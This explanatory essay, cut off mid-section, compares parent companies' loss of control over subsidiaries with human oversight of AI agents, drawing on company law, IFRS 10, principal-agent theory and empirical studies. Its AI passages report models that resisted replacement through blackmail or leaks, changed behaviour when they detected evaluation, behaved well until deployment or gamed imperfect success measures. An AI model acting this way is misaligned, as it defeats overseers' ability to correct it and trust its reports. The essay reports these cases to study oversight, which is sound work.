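# Why parent companies lose control of subsidiaries, and what that predicts for human oversight of AI-run operations

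## What it means for a parent company to control a subsidiary

A parent company controls another company, called its subsidiary, usually by holding most of the subsidiary's voting shares. A parent and all its subsidiaries form a corporate group, and most large businesses are corporate groups. A bank or carmaker that customers know by one name may legally be two hundred companies, each with its own contracts, staff and debts. A company's shareholders normally elect a small board of directors to govern it, and the board chooses the senior managers.

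A parent company can own every share of a subsidiary and pick all its directors, yet neither know nor decide what the subsidiary does. Economists, judges and regulators have worked on this problem for decades. It is now also relevant to firms that hand daily operations to AI agents (programs that carry out long series of actions on their own) and appoint people to supervise them.

### Votes, directors, budgets and reporting lines

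Under *Meaning of “subsidiary” etc*, a section of Britain's Companies Act, one company is a subsidiary of another if the other holds a majority of its votes, is a shareholder with the right to appoint or remove most of its directors, or is a shareholder that controls most of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders. A subsidiary's own subsidiaries also count as subsidiaries of the company at the top. The *Overview of the legal/regulatory framework with respect to the duties and responsibilities*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares how 45 jurisdictions regulate corporate groups and their directors. Nearly all the definitions it collected were based on control, through a majority of the shares, the power to appoint most of the board, or a contract with the same effect.

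Votes matter mainly because they decide who sits on the board. Under the part of the British Companies Act on *A company's directors* (2023), shareholders can dismiss a director early by ordinary resolution, meaning a simple majority, whatever the director's agreement with the company says. They must give special notice and vote at a meeting, which, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, protects the director's right to be heard. This process takes time and gives the director warning, though a subsidiary's own constitution may offer a faster route.

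Between such votes, a parent governs mostly by approving the subsidiary's budget, setting the sum above which local managers need permission, setting the pay of the most senior managers and requiring regular figures. Many of these managers also have a second boss. The subsidiary's head of finance, for instance, may report to both the subsidiary's chief executive and the group's finance director. Most of the actual supervision happens through these reporting lines.

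Company law often gives a parent limited help in overseeing its subsidiaries. In 33 of the 45 jurisdictions that the OECD surveyed, no rule specific to company groups entitles one member to non-public information from another. Norway does require a subsidiary's board to supply the information that the parent's board requests, and Chile lets a parent's directors inspect a subsidiary's books and attend its board meetings without a vote. Nineteen jurisdictions have no explicit rule that a parent's board must oversee risk management across the group. These counts probably overstate the problem in practice, because a parent that can dismiss a subsidiary's directors can usually get them to answer its questions, though it has to know what to ask.

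### A separate person in law

A subsidiary is a legal person distinct from its owner, so it holds its own property and owes its own debts. This separate legal status comes with limited liability, the rule that a company's owners, including parent companies, lose no more than they invested if the company cannot pay its debts.

Suppose a parent puts $1 million into a new subsidiary, which borrows another $2 million from a bank and builds a chemical plant worth $3 million. A leak then does $5 million of damage to the neighbours. The subsidiary now owes $7 million, but even if the plant sells for its full value, the sale raises only $3 million. The bank and the neighbours are left $4 million short, while the parent loses only the $1 million it invested. If the parent had run the plant as one of its own departments, it would have had to pay that $4 million as well and would have lost $5 million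 in total.

A court can set the separation aside and make the parent pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but most jurisdictions in the OECD survey reserve this for exceptional cases such as fraud. In the example, a parent that stands to lose $1 million from a $5 million leak has less reason to pay for inspections than one that stands to lose the whole amount.

Separate personality also complicates giving orders to a subsidiary. The OECD found that in 35 of the 45 jurisdictions, directors owe their loyalty exclusively to the company on whose board they sit, even when another company controls it. Some countries make exceptions. Portuguese law, for example, allows certain parents to issue binding instructions that harm the subsidiary, and excuses the subsidiary's directors for carrying them out. Elsewhere, a director who refuses a harmful order from the parent may be doing what the law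 requires.

The law separates a parent from its subsidiary more strictly for some purposes than for others. *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups* (Pargendler, 2023) traces how courts and legislatures in several countries have come to give a parent's shareholders some rights in its subsidiaries, for example to inspect a subsidiary's books or sue its directors. Those shareholders are still mostly protected from liability to the subsidiary's creditors.

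### The size of groups

A parent company may have many subsidiaries to oversee. *Director Essentials* (Koo and Lajoux, 2026), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors, cites a 2025 study of 696 companies listed on 17 stock exchanges in the United States and Europe. Together those companies owned or controlled 118,225 subsidiaries, an average of about 170 each. A board that spent just one hour a year on each of 170 subsidiaries would need more than four full working weeks.

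Pargendler found that the 100 largest American public companies by revenue reported a mean of 204 significant subsidiaries for 2020. The median was 116, because a minority of very large groups raised the mean. The true numbers are likely higher, since there is evidence that companies leave subsidiaries in tax havens off their lists.

*Ownership Chains in Multinational Enterprises* (Miricola, Rungi and Santoni, 2025) finds that multinational firms own 54% of their subsidiaries only indirectly, through other subsidiaries, in chains that can cross up to seven countries. A subsidiary may also have no board of its own. Koo and Lajoux point out that subsidiaries generally don't need one, especially when the parent owns them outright, because the parent's board can govern them. Without local boards, there are fewer people between the parent's directors and the local managers, and one set of directors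 has many companies to oversee.

### The accounting test of control

Accountants need a yes-or-no answer to the question of control, because a parent must normally publish consolidated financial statements, which present the whole group as if it were a single business. The international rule is IFRS 10. The International Accounting Standards Board issued it in May 2011 to replace an older standard, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011). Australia has taken over its text, and under the current Australian version, AASB (2026), an investor controls a company only if it has all of the following:

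1. power, meaning existing rights that give it the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns;
2. exposure, or rights, to variable returns, so that what the investor receives rises or falls with the company's performance;
3. a link between the two, meaning the ability to use its power to affect those returns.

A bank that has lent the company money has variable returns, since the company may default, but the bank usually lacks the power to direct the company's activities. A hired manager may make every important decision and still not control the company, because someone who decides on another's behalf counts as an agent. The investor must treat the rights it has delegated to an agent as its own. If one party alone can dismiss the decision maker without giving a reason, that is enough to make the decision maker an agent. A parent can therefore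 delegate every decision and still control the subsidiary for accounting purposes.

A parent can have power under this test even if it has never used its rights, but the rights must be substantive, meaning that the holder has the practical ability to exercise them. AASB lists barriers to this, including being unable to obtain the necessary information and having no other managers willing or able to take over a specialised job. It also matters whether the holder would benefit from using the right, and whether it could do so when the decisions have to be made.

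Under the standard, an investor can control a company before it is able to change the company's policies. In one of the standard's worked examples, an investor holds most of the votes in a company whose policies can be changed only at a shareholders' meeting, and no meeting can be held for at least 30 days. The investor has control from the moment it acquires the shares, because nobody else can change the policies sooner. This is sensible for a company whose policies change only at shareholders' meetings, but an automated system that made one decision a second would make about 2.6 million in the same 30 days. The subsidiary's figures in the group accounts can be out of date by even longer. Where it is impracticable to prepare a subsidiary's accounts to the parent's reporting date, the parent may use accounts dated up to three months apart from its own, adjusted for significant events in between.

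When a parent loses control of a subsidiary, it must take the subsidiary out of the group's accounts. Suppose a foreign government takes over the running of a wholly owned subsidiary with assets of $10 million and debts of $6 million. The parent removes both figures from the group's balance sheet and records the shares it still holds at their fair value on that day, perhaps $1 million. It reports a loss of $3 million, the difference between that value and the subsidiary's $4 million of net assets. Goodwill and outside shareholders would complicate the calculation. As in this example, a parent can lose control through an outside event, without doing anything itself. A companion standard, AASB's *Interests in subsidiaries*, requires the parent to publish enough information for readers to evaluate the consequences.

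### Three kinds of lost control

Company accounts record loss of control on a specific date, but the failures that matter for oversight often have none. A parent may keep consolidating a subsidiary for years while the parent's directors know little about what happens there. It helps to sort these failures by where the chain of control between parent and subsidiary breaks.

Sometimes a parent has all the legal power it needs over a subsidiary but does not use it because it does not know there is a reason to. Managers may hide a matter, the regular reports may have no place for it, or nobody at head office may ask about it.

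Sometimes a parent knows what its subsidiary is doing but cannot make it obey, as when the Chinese arm of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia openly rejected instructions from head office in 2025. Better reporting does not solve this problem. Control then depends on who can operate the bank accounts and computer systems, and whose orders the staff and local authorities accept.

A subsidiary can also obey too late. The order is right and the managers carry it out, but the money has gone or the plant has already leaked. Only a faster channel or a limit the parent had set beforehand would have helped. Often the parent orders late because it learned late, but it can also see a loss as it happens and have no means of stopping it before the next meeting.

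### Four conditions of meaningful oversight

Turned round, these failures give a test for anyone whose job is to watch over the work of others. Oversight is meaningful when four conditions hold together:

1. The overseer learns of a matter in time.
2. The overseer can judge it.
3. The overseer can issue an order that takes effect.
4. The overseer has reason to do so.

Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. Prompt and complete reports are of little use to a director who cannot understand them, and an expert who sees a danger cannot prevent it if no one carries out their orders. Three of the conditions closely resemble parts of the IFRS 10 rules on substantive rights, which cover information and timing, the practical ability to act, and the benefit from acting. The ability to judge has no clear counterpart in those rules, so a shareholder who does not understand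 a business at all can still control it in the accounting sense.

The last condition can't be taken for granted, because limited liability weakens an owner's reason to want its property well run, as the chemical plant shows. Fear of being held responsible may weaken it too. The OECD notes that some parents' boards may be reluctant to take on more responsibility for their subsidiaries' actions, in case this looks like an admission that the parent is liable.

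### The comparison with AI

Both a corporate group and an AI-run business have an operating layer that makes day-to-day decisions and an oversight layer whose members are there to watch, correct and stop the operating layer. The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Role | Corporate group | AI-run operation |
|---|---|---|
| Has the operation run for its benefit | Owner (the parent company) | Deploying company (the firm that puts the agents to work) |
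| Oversight layer | Board | Human supervisors |
| Operating layer | Subsidiary managers | AI agents |
| Main source of information | Reports, such as accounts and budgets | Logs, the automatic records of what the agents did |

This comparison needs testing, because AI agents could prove easier or harder to control than subsidiaries. A company can record every step its agents take and can switch a program off without special notice or a hearing, which no parent can do with a board of human directors. But human managers, unlike agents, have careers and savings to lose and work at a speed other people can follow. AI agents are also not ordinarily separate legal persons, so a firm does not limit its liability merely by using them. If parents lose control of subsidiaries mainly because managers pursue their own pay and standing, we may learn little about software from the record of corporate groups.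 If the main causes are that subordinates hold the information and supervisors have too much to watch and too little time, the same problems should arise with AI agents, and the agents' speed would make them worse. Supervisors who cannot meet the four conditions could still be useful to the deploying company by taking the blame.

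## Economic theory: why the right to decide is not the power to decide

Economists treat a parent company's difficulty controlling its subsidiaries as a case of the principal-agent problem. The problem arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, that knows more about the work and has somewhat different aims. A salaried manager is an agent in this sense, and a computer program may be one too.

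### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists distinguish two things the principal doesn't know. Hidden information is what the agent is like before the work starts, such as whether a job applicant has overstated a skill, and it leads to adverse selection. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards, out of the principal's sight, and it leads to moral hazard.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden action with a gold mine. The employer sees how much gold the miner finds but not how hard the miner works. A good find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing from working hard and so doesn't, and the mine brings in $1,000 on average. A bonus of $100 for a good find is just enough to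 make hard work worthwhile, and the employer's average profit rises to about $1,433.

Most principals also have to monitor their agents. In 1976, the economists Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegation into three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances (bonding), and the residual loss, which is the value lost because the agent still makes some decisions differently than the principal would. A parent can usually reduce the residual loss by spending more on monitoring, but at some point the extra monitoring costs more than it saves. Even a well-run group will therefore accept some loss of control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's analysis to software.

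### How the subordinate comes to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and at least one is so bad that neither would choose at random.

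1. Both investigate. The subordinate learns what all the projects are worth with probability *e*, and the superior does so with probability *E*. Each can raise the chance by working harder, at increasing cost.
2. A subordinate who has learned the answer proposes the project that he or she likes best, perhaps because it helps a career or takes less work. This project also suits the superior with probability *a*, which measures how far their interests coincide. A subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and proposes nothing.
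3. The superior decides. An informed superior picks the project that is best for the superior, whatever the subordinate proposed. An uninformed one approves the proposal unread, since it is better than nothing on average and any other choice would be a guess.

When the superior is uninformed, the subordinate has real authority, even though nobody has disobeyed or broken a rule. The superior could reverse any decision but doesn't know which ones to reverse.

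How hard a superior investigates depends on how much they could gain over approving the subordinate's proposals unread. If the subordinate nearly always has a proposal, and it nearly always suits the superior, investigating gains little. The superior therefore investigates less as the subordinate becomes more able and better trusted.

A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects, so close supervision discourages initiative. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with offences such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's also has reason to withhold information that would help the superior investigate, because a well-informed superior overrules more often.

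### A worked example

Suppose that a good project is worth 1 to the superior, an unsuitable one is worth nothing, and becoming informed with probability *E* costs *E*². The superior's expected gain is then

*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* − *E*²

The first term covers cases where the superior is informed and picks a good project. The second covers cases where the superior is uninformed and the subordinate proposes a project that happens to suit the superior. The gain is greatest where its slope with respect to *E* is zero, which means 1 − *ea* − 2*E* = 0, or *E* = (1 − *ea*)/2.

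An unsuitable proposal goes through when the superior is uninformed and the subordinate makes one, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*(1 − *a*). The table sets *a* at 0.9 and compares a subordinate who rarely has a proposal with one who nearly always does.

| | *e* = 0.4 | *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the superior is informed (*E*) | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Chance that an unsuitable proposal goes through | 0.03 | 0.09 |
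| Superior's expected gain, after the cost of investigating | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The superior with the abler subordinate checks far less, approves three times as many unsuitable projects and is much better off. Part of the increase in bad approvals comes from the larger number of proposals. Even if the superior had investigated as much as before, the figure would have risen to about 0.06.

The example holds *e* fixed. In the full model, the subordinate responds to a less attentive superior by working harder, which raises *e* and gives the superior even less reason to check. The example also assumes that the superior knows *e* and *a*, and that an investigation reveals either everything or nothing.

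The most important assumption is that the superior loses nothing when an unsuitable project goes through. If the superior instead loses an amount *L*, a proposal approved unread is worth 0.9 − 0.1*L* on average, so the superior should stop approving proposals unread once *L* is above 9. With a loss of 20, the superior does best to reject everything not investigated and raise *E* to 0.5, and no unsuitable project goes through. But if limited liability caps the superior's share of that loss at 1, approving unread is again the better choice. With the abler subordinate, *E* then drops to 0.12, an unsuitable project goes through about 8% of the time, and outsiders bear the remaining 19 of the loss when it does. The owner of the chemical plant was in this position.

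### Busy superiors and urgent decisions

A superior with many subordinates has to divide a fixed amount of attention among them. If the burden of investigating depends on the superior's total effort, a superior with ten of the weaker subordinates in the table has a 0.032 probability of becoming informed about each one's work, compared with 0.32 for a superior with only one. But Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded. It takes on more subordinates than the superior's attention alone would justify, because subordinates show more initiative when their superior is too busy to interfere much. On this view, a group with 170 subsidiaries may have deliberately accepted weak oversight, which is sensible only if no single subsidiary can do ruinous harm.

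Urgency has a similar effect. If investigating would delay a product that will soon be obsolete, the superior investigates only briefly, or not at all if they trust the subordinate enough. Incentive pay, the usual remedy when a superior can't observe a subordinate's effort, also shifts real authority to the subordinate. A subordinate who receives part of the profit finds more projects, and the superior, who keeps less of it, gains less from checking them.

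Aghion and Tirole offered little systematic evidence for any of this and acknowledged that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule proposals would understate their authority, because subordinates don't propose what they expect to be rejected. Aghion and Tirole noted a growing view among legal specialists that a parent company with fewer subsidiaries to watch should bear more liability, because it has more real control over each. But they warned that heavy liability could lead firms to split off activities that they would run better together.

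### Subsidiaries that make honest mistakes

The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model is never mistaken, but managers of real subsidiaries often are. In *Understanding Agency Problems in Headquarters-Subsidiary Relationships in Multinational Corporations*, Kostova, Nell and Hoenen (2018) built a model in which these relationships go wrong for two reasons. One is self-interest, by which they mean a settled habit of putting the subsidiary before the group. The other is bounded rationality, the limits on how much information people can take in and how well they can judge it. Bounded rationality can make a loyal subsidiary fail at its task, which the management scholar John Hendry called "honest incompetence". The two causes combine into four kinds of behaviour.

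| Behaviour | Self-interest | Incompetence | An example of where to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | High | Low | A group of largely independent national businesses; subsidiary in a rich, individualistic country |
| Erroneous | Low | High | A centrally run group; subsidiary in a poorer, collectivist country |
| Unpredictable | High | High | A group whose units share shifting responsibilities; subsidiary in an emerging market very unlike the parent's home |
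| Dutiful | Low | Low | A centrally run group; subsidiary in a rich country much like the parent's home |

An opportunistic subsidiary might report that it has adopted a head-office policy and then ignore it, while an erroneous one tries to follow the policy but misreads it. Independence encourages local managers to put their own unit first, but it also leaves them with a few financial targets that are hard to misunderstand. In a group whose units share responsibilities, goals are vaguer and other units send conflicting messages, so mistakes are more likely. Kostova and colleagues expect cultural and institutional distance from head office to worsen both opportunism and error, which statistical studies can test.

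These are propositions, not findings, and the ones about national culture are the weakest. Staff in a collectivist country should be loyal to the group, but may be disloyal if they regard head office as outsiders. Almost any result would fit this prediction unless the researcher knew beforehand how the staff saw head office. More usefully, Kostova and colleagues observe that monitoring and incentives may curb opportunism but do little against honest incompetence. A bonus does not help a manager who has misunderstood the task, and monitoring reveals the mistake only to a reviewer who understands the task better.

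### Minutes per review

So far the superior has chosen how much to check, but if the operation is fast enough, there may be no choice. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items to review in a period, *L* is now the time needed to review one item properly, and *C* is the reviewers' available time.

Suppose a set of AI agents makes 600 decisions an hour and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 1,800 minutes of work an hour, or thirty people working without breaks. A single reviewer could check 20 decisions properly, about 3% of the total, or spend six seconds on each of the 600. Small operations run into the same limit. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI secretary that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. If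 it handled 40 items an hour and each check took three minutes, checking them all would take two full-time reviewers.

Reviewers who fall behind must skip items or hurry. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

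Checking a random sample is more likely to catch repeated errors than one-off errors. If the agents make the same mistake 20 times, a reviewer who samples one decision in thirty has about an even chance of seeing it at least once, but only a 3% chance of catching a disaster that happens once.

Hiring more reviewers may only postpone the problem. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise fixed staff delays it by 2.6 years. But that analysis concerns fields such as patent examination, where anyone may submit and nobody controls the volume. A company decides how many agents it runs, so it can stay within the limit if it accepts less of the speed it wanted from them. Where a computer can verify the output, as with much software, people may need to review only a little of it. Naito also describes the constraint as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated on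 real institutions.

### How AI agents differ from managers

AI agents are easier to oversee than managers in some ways. A company can log everything an agent does, test it on thousands of cases before giving it real work, and copy the version that did best. Whoever holds the underlying model can also retrain it. In the worked example, testing gives the superior an estimate of *a* before the first real decision, while a parent company may need years to learn how far to trust a manager. Aghion and Tirole's superior leaves subordinates alone partly to save the effort of checking and partly because close supervision weakens their initiative. For AI agents, mainly the first reason remains, because there is no obvious reason why a program would look less hard for good projects after someone overrules it.

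Other differences make oversight harder. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, that a failure can spread too fast for a person to step in, and that dismissal and lawsuits don't deter AI agents. Many agents may also be copies of a single design and share its flaws. If 100 managers each have an independent 1% chance of making a serious error this year, they will make about one such error on average. With 100 copies of one agent, the same average could come from a 1% chance that all of them fail together.

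Shared flaws also make it less reliable to have one AI check another. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model may therefore approve errors it was supposed to catch.

Language models also tend to invent answers and misjudge their own confidence, whereas the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model admits to having found nothing. Suppose an agent that finds nothing useful proposes a worthless project anyway, and the superior can't tell it is worthless without investigating. In the worked example, the chance of approving something unsuitable then rises from 3% to 44% with the weaker agent, and from 9% to 13% with the abler one. Greater ability lowers the risk here, though the superior still hardly checks.

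Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why a supervisor who can log everything may still know less than the agent. Each agent works from material that the supervisor hasn't read. Nobody can reliably predict what a large model will do from its internal numbers, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Reading the whole log can also take longer than doing the task.

They anticipate the objection that better technology will one day let an AI supervisor see everything, and reply that nobody would delegate if monitoring were free. This goes too far, since a company might well delegate to an agent because the agent is better at the work. They also reply, more convincingly, that seeing a model's internal states is different from understanding what it is trying to do.

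### Where the theory breaks down

The 2026 papers on AI delegation disagree about how much of principal-agent theory applies to AI. Baum and colleagues think its vocabulary transfers well, but not one of its main assumptions, that the agent has interests of its own which the principal can align with incentives. They replace diverging interests with misalignment and drift, meaning that training may leave an agent with tendencies that depart from its instructions, or that the agent may develop them later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that incentive pay does not work on software, which leaves monitoring and built-in limits on what the agent can do. The principal-agent problem remains, because no instruction covers every case and the agent may act on material, such as a seller's web page, that the principal never sees and would have rejected.

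In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda. They expect this to change once agents act for many owners with conflicting aims. Even without a hidden agenda, an agent may learn in training to score well on an imperfect measure of success without achieving what its designers wanted. They also note that models in controlled experiments have detected when they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, which makes an estimate of *a* from testing less reliable.

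Rauba and colleagues disagree and argue that the theory fits AI agents well. They point to tests in which models from every developer examined sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. They classify secretly working against the principal as hidden action, and behaving well until deployment to gain trust as hidden information. Like the economists, they propose designing rules and rewards that make honesty serve the agent's interests. But they concede that it is unclear what a contract with a language model would be, and they leave open what could take the place of the miner's bonus.

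This dispute matters more for the remedies than for Aghion and Tirole's main result. In their model, *a* measures only how often a proposal suits the superior, regardless of whether unsuitable proposals come from selfishness, misunderstanding or faulty training. The superior checks less because checking takes time and the proposals are usually good, whether they come from a capable manager or a capable program.

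Another objection is that the principal may not control the agent's limits. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, points out that standard theory lets the principal redesign the agent's incentives and controls. A company that rents a model can write its instructions but cannot change the vendor's training, an arrangement Park calls "stacked delegation". In one experiment, he compared an open model before and after the training that instils values such as honesty and the avoidance of harm. After the training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave a legitimate reason to, and leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Such limits may also stop a company from using a model to do something harmful. But managers remain responsible for choosing among options that the vendor has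 helped to set, and in Aghion and Tirole's terms, a system that proposes the options can gain real authority even if managers still approve each decision.

If nobody can review the actions one by one, the principal can try to decide more in advance. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the principal writes down rules, values and when the agent must stop and ask. Human subordinates pick up much of this through training and conversation, but an agent needs it spelled out. Afterwards, the principal inspects the logs and revises the rules. The AI secretary might have orders to refer every message from a journalist and never to send out unpublished results. If it refers two of every 40 items, each hour of its work creates six minutes of reviewing for the principal instead of 120.

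Baum and colleagues recognise that this can create an illusion of control, because the principal may write the wrong rules, the system may translate them badly, the agent may not comply, or the inspection may miss what happened. The agent also still holds the information. If it does not recognise that a message contains unpublished results, it will send the message without referring it to the principal, who can find out only from the log afterwards.

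## Statistical studies of corporate groups: distance, attention and liability

Researchers have tested ideas like Aghion and Tirole's on large numbers of real companies. Simply comparing plants near headquarters with plants far away is unreliable, because companies choose where to put their plants. A firm might keep its newest factory close to home, and that factory would probably do well anywhere. The best studies instead use an outside event that made oversight easier, or gave parents less reason to bother with it, and measure what happened at the affected plants.

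### Shorter flights from headquarters

In 1985, the quickest way to fly from Boston to Memphis was through Atlanta. The next year Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began direct flights, so a company based in Boston could reach a Memphis factory much faster. *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2013) combined US Census records on manufacturing plants from 1977 to 2005 with official data on domestic flights, and found 10,533 plants that became quicker to reach from headquarters because of such flight changes. The average saving was 1 hour 43 minutes each way, a quarter of the journey.

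Giroud's method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in investment instead of levels. Suppose investment at the Memphis plant rises from 10% to 12% of its capital after the direct flight begins, while investment at plants without a new route rises from 10% to 11%. The estimated effect of the route is one percentage point. The subtraction removes anything that affected all plants equally, such as lower interest rates. A boom in Memphis might still attract both airlines and investment, so Giroud also controlled for how other plants in the area and the company's other plants were doing.

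At the plants that became easier to reach, investment rose by 8% to 9%, or roughly $213,000 to $239,000 a plant in 1997 dollars. Productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials, rose by 1.3% to 1.4%. If headquarters had already known all it needed to and local managers had shared its aims, a faster journey should have made no difference. In theory, easier travel could also have lowered investment and productivity, because close supervision can discourage local managers from looking for good projects, but on average any such effect was smaller than the gain.

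The size of the effect depended on how much time the route saved, how thinly headquarters was staffed and what other means of communication existed.

| Plants or period | Rise in investment |
|---|---|
| One-way journey shortened by less than an hour | No clear effect |
| One-way journey shortened by more than two hours | 15% |
| Headquarters with many staff for each plant | 6% |
| Headquarters with few staff for each plant | 12% |
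| Before 1986 | 13% |
| 1986 to 1995 | 10% |
| After 1995 | 5% |

Two findings count against the possibility that plants due to expand lobbied for their own air routes. First, investment did not rise until six to twelve months after the flights began, and productivity did not rise until twelve to eighteen months after. Second, Giroud found that the effect was at least as large for 977 plants whose journey became faster because of a change somewhere else on the route. A plant in Little Rock, for example, benefited from the new Boston–Memphis flight although its own connection to Memphis stayed the same, and it is hard to see why an airline would have opened that route for the plant's sake.

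Giroud did not observe the visits. The gains may have come from headquarters learning more or from plant managers working harder because they expected visitors, and he can't separate the two explanations with his data. His sample included plants whether or not they belonged to separate subsidiaries, so the results concern distance, not legal separation.

Some of the gain to one plant may also have come at the expense of others. Giroud and Mueller found in 2015 that employment rose at plants with better connections to headquarters and fell at the same firms' other plants, leaving total employment about the same. This is consistent with headquarters having limited money and attention and giving more of both to the plants it can monitor more easily.

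### Branches that shrank

*Connectivity and Misallocation in Multi-Unit Firms* (Chauvin, Chauvin and Chaves, 2025) applied the same approach to Brazil and found nearly the opposite result. The study covered 3,938 firms and their 10,288 establishments between 2000 and 2017. It compared branches that gained a direct flight to headquarters with branches in the same city whose headquarters were elsewhere. A direct flight raised a branch's risk of closing within the next year by 12.6 percentage points, from an average of about 5% to nearly 18%. Surviving branches employed 7.5% fewer production workers and stayed smaller for years.

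Chauvin and colleagues suggest that local managers like large staffs and can hire too many people when nobody from headquarters visits. Easier travel would expose the overstaffing. It may also let the firm close a branch and serve its customers from headquarters, which makes most sense when the branch is fairly near. The results fit both ideas. Job cuts were larger at distant branches, closures were more common at near ones, and both effects were stronger where headquarters had few managers for each branch. However, the study inferred overstaffing from this pattern and did not measure it directly.

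Better access to a unit can therefore lead headquarters to invest more in it or to close it, so neither investment nor employment is a good measure of oversight by itself. But in both countries headquarters made different decisions once it had better access to its units, and the difference was largest where its managers had had the least time to spare.

### Visits and misconduct

Penalties for breaking the law are closer to the failures that parents worry about. The accounting researchers Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied how these penalties changed when flight times changed, and summarised the work in *Corporate misconduct and manager visits*, published in Strategic Finance. They matched 423,599 American facilities, including offices, mines, shops and factories, with penalties that more than 44 federal agencies imposed between 2000 and 2017. When the flight from headquarters became at least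 two hours shorter each way, penalties fell by 23.4%.

The result could have gone the other way, because a visiting executive may put more pressure on local managers to hit their targets and so encourage them to cut corners. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos mention Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, who was known for surprise visits and for a policy of dismissing the weakest tenth of the staff.

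This result rests on a small part of the sample, because only about 2.5% of the facilities had any recorded violation in the whole period. A penalty also requires a regulator to notice a violation, so a facility that became better at hiding its violations would look like one that had reformed. The researchers conclude that it is more efficient for a manager to visit than to check in remotely, but they only compared long flights with short ones. A company that put the same effort into better remote checks might have done as well.

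The size of the effect after 2000 is striking, because the effect of new routes on investment had already shrunk by then. Perhaps email and video calls are good enough for discussing next year's budget but not for noticing that workers have removed the guard from a machine. Economists distinguish hard information, such as a sales figure, which is easy to pass on, from soft information, which only the person who produced it can directly verify. A local manager who is breaking the rules has a strong incentive to keep the evidence in a form that headquarters can't verify.

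### How far a bank's management carries

Researchers can also measure control in banking groups, because US regulators require detailed accounts from each bank in a group. Berger and DeYoung (2002), in *Technological Progress and the Geographic Expansion of the Banking Industry*, ranked nearly all US commercial banks by efficiency for each year from 1985 to 1998. They assumed that a group's senior managers sat at its largest bank, the lead bank. They then estimated a number for how much the ranks of the group's other banks rose and fell with the lead bank's. A value of 0 would mean that the lead bank's efficiency made no difference to the others, while a value near 1 would mean that senior managers passed on their methods almost completely. At a value of 0.2, a lead bank 50 places higher in the ranking would have affiliates 10 places higher on average.

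They measured the effect of distance similarly, by how much an affiliate's rank fell as its distance in miles from the lead bank grew. Control increased over the period and the effect of distance weakened somewhat, even though the average distance between lead banks and their affiliates grew from 123 to 189 miles. *The Effects of Geographic Expansion on Bank Efficiency* (Berger and DeYoung, 2001), an earlier study of more than 7,000 banks between 1993 and 1998, had found that control weakened with distance, but that the effect on efficiency was modest. Some well-run groups seemed able to overcome it.

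Berger and DeYoung attribute the trend to computers and telecommunications, which fits Giroud's finding that air routes mattered less over time. But they inferred this from the trend itself, after allowing for changes in competition and other market conditions, and did not observe which groups had bought which systems. Groups may also buy banks that resemble their own, in which case the ranks of a lead bank and its affiliates would move together to some extent even if the group had no control over the affiliates.

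Berger and DeYoung also review research that is less encouraging for head offices. In several large American banks and one Canadian bank, branches differed in efficiency almost as much as unrelated banks did. A branch has no separate legal existence and no board that could object to an order, so the right to give orders evidently doesn't make branches equally efficient. Studies with few branches, mostly in Europe, found much smaller differences, though the statistical method may explain this.

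Companies with complex operations can have control problems even when they are financially healthy. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) studied 779 American companies that disclosed a material weakness between 2002 and 2005, meaning a flaw in their internal controls serious enough to let a large error into the accounts. Companies with weaknesses that affected the whole business tended to be small, young and short of money. Those with weaknesses confined to particular accounts were more often financially healthy but had complicated, diverse and fast-changing operations. These are correlations, and the sample excludes companies whose weaknesses nobody found.

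### Unapproved initiatives that paid off

Losing control of a decision doesn't always cost the parent money. Subsidiary managers often know their market better than head office does, and some act on that knowledge without permission. "Rebels with a parent company", an article in the Ivey Business Journal, was written by someone who ran a multinational's national subsidiary and interviewed 24 heads of subsidiaries for a doctorate on such managers.

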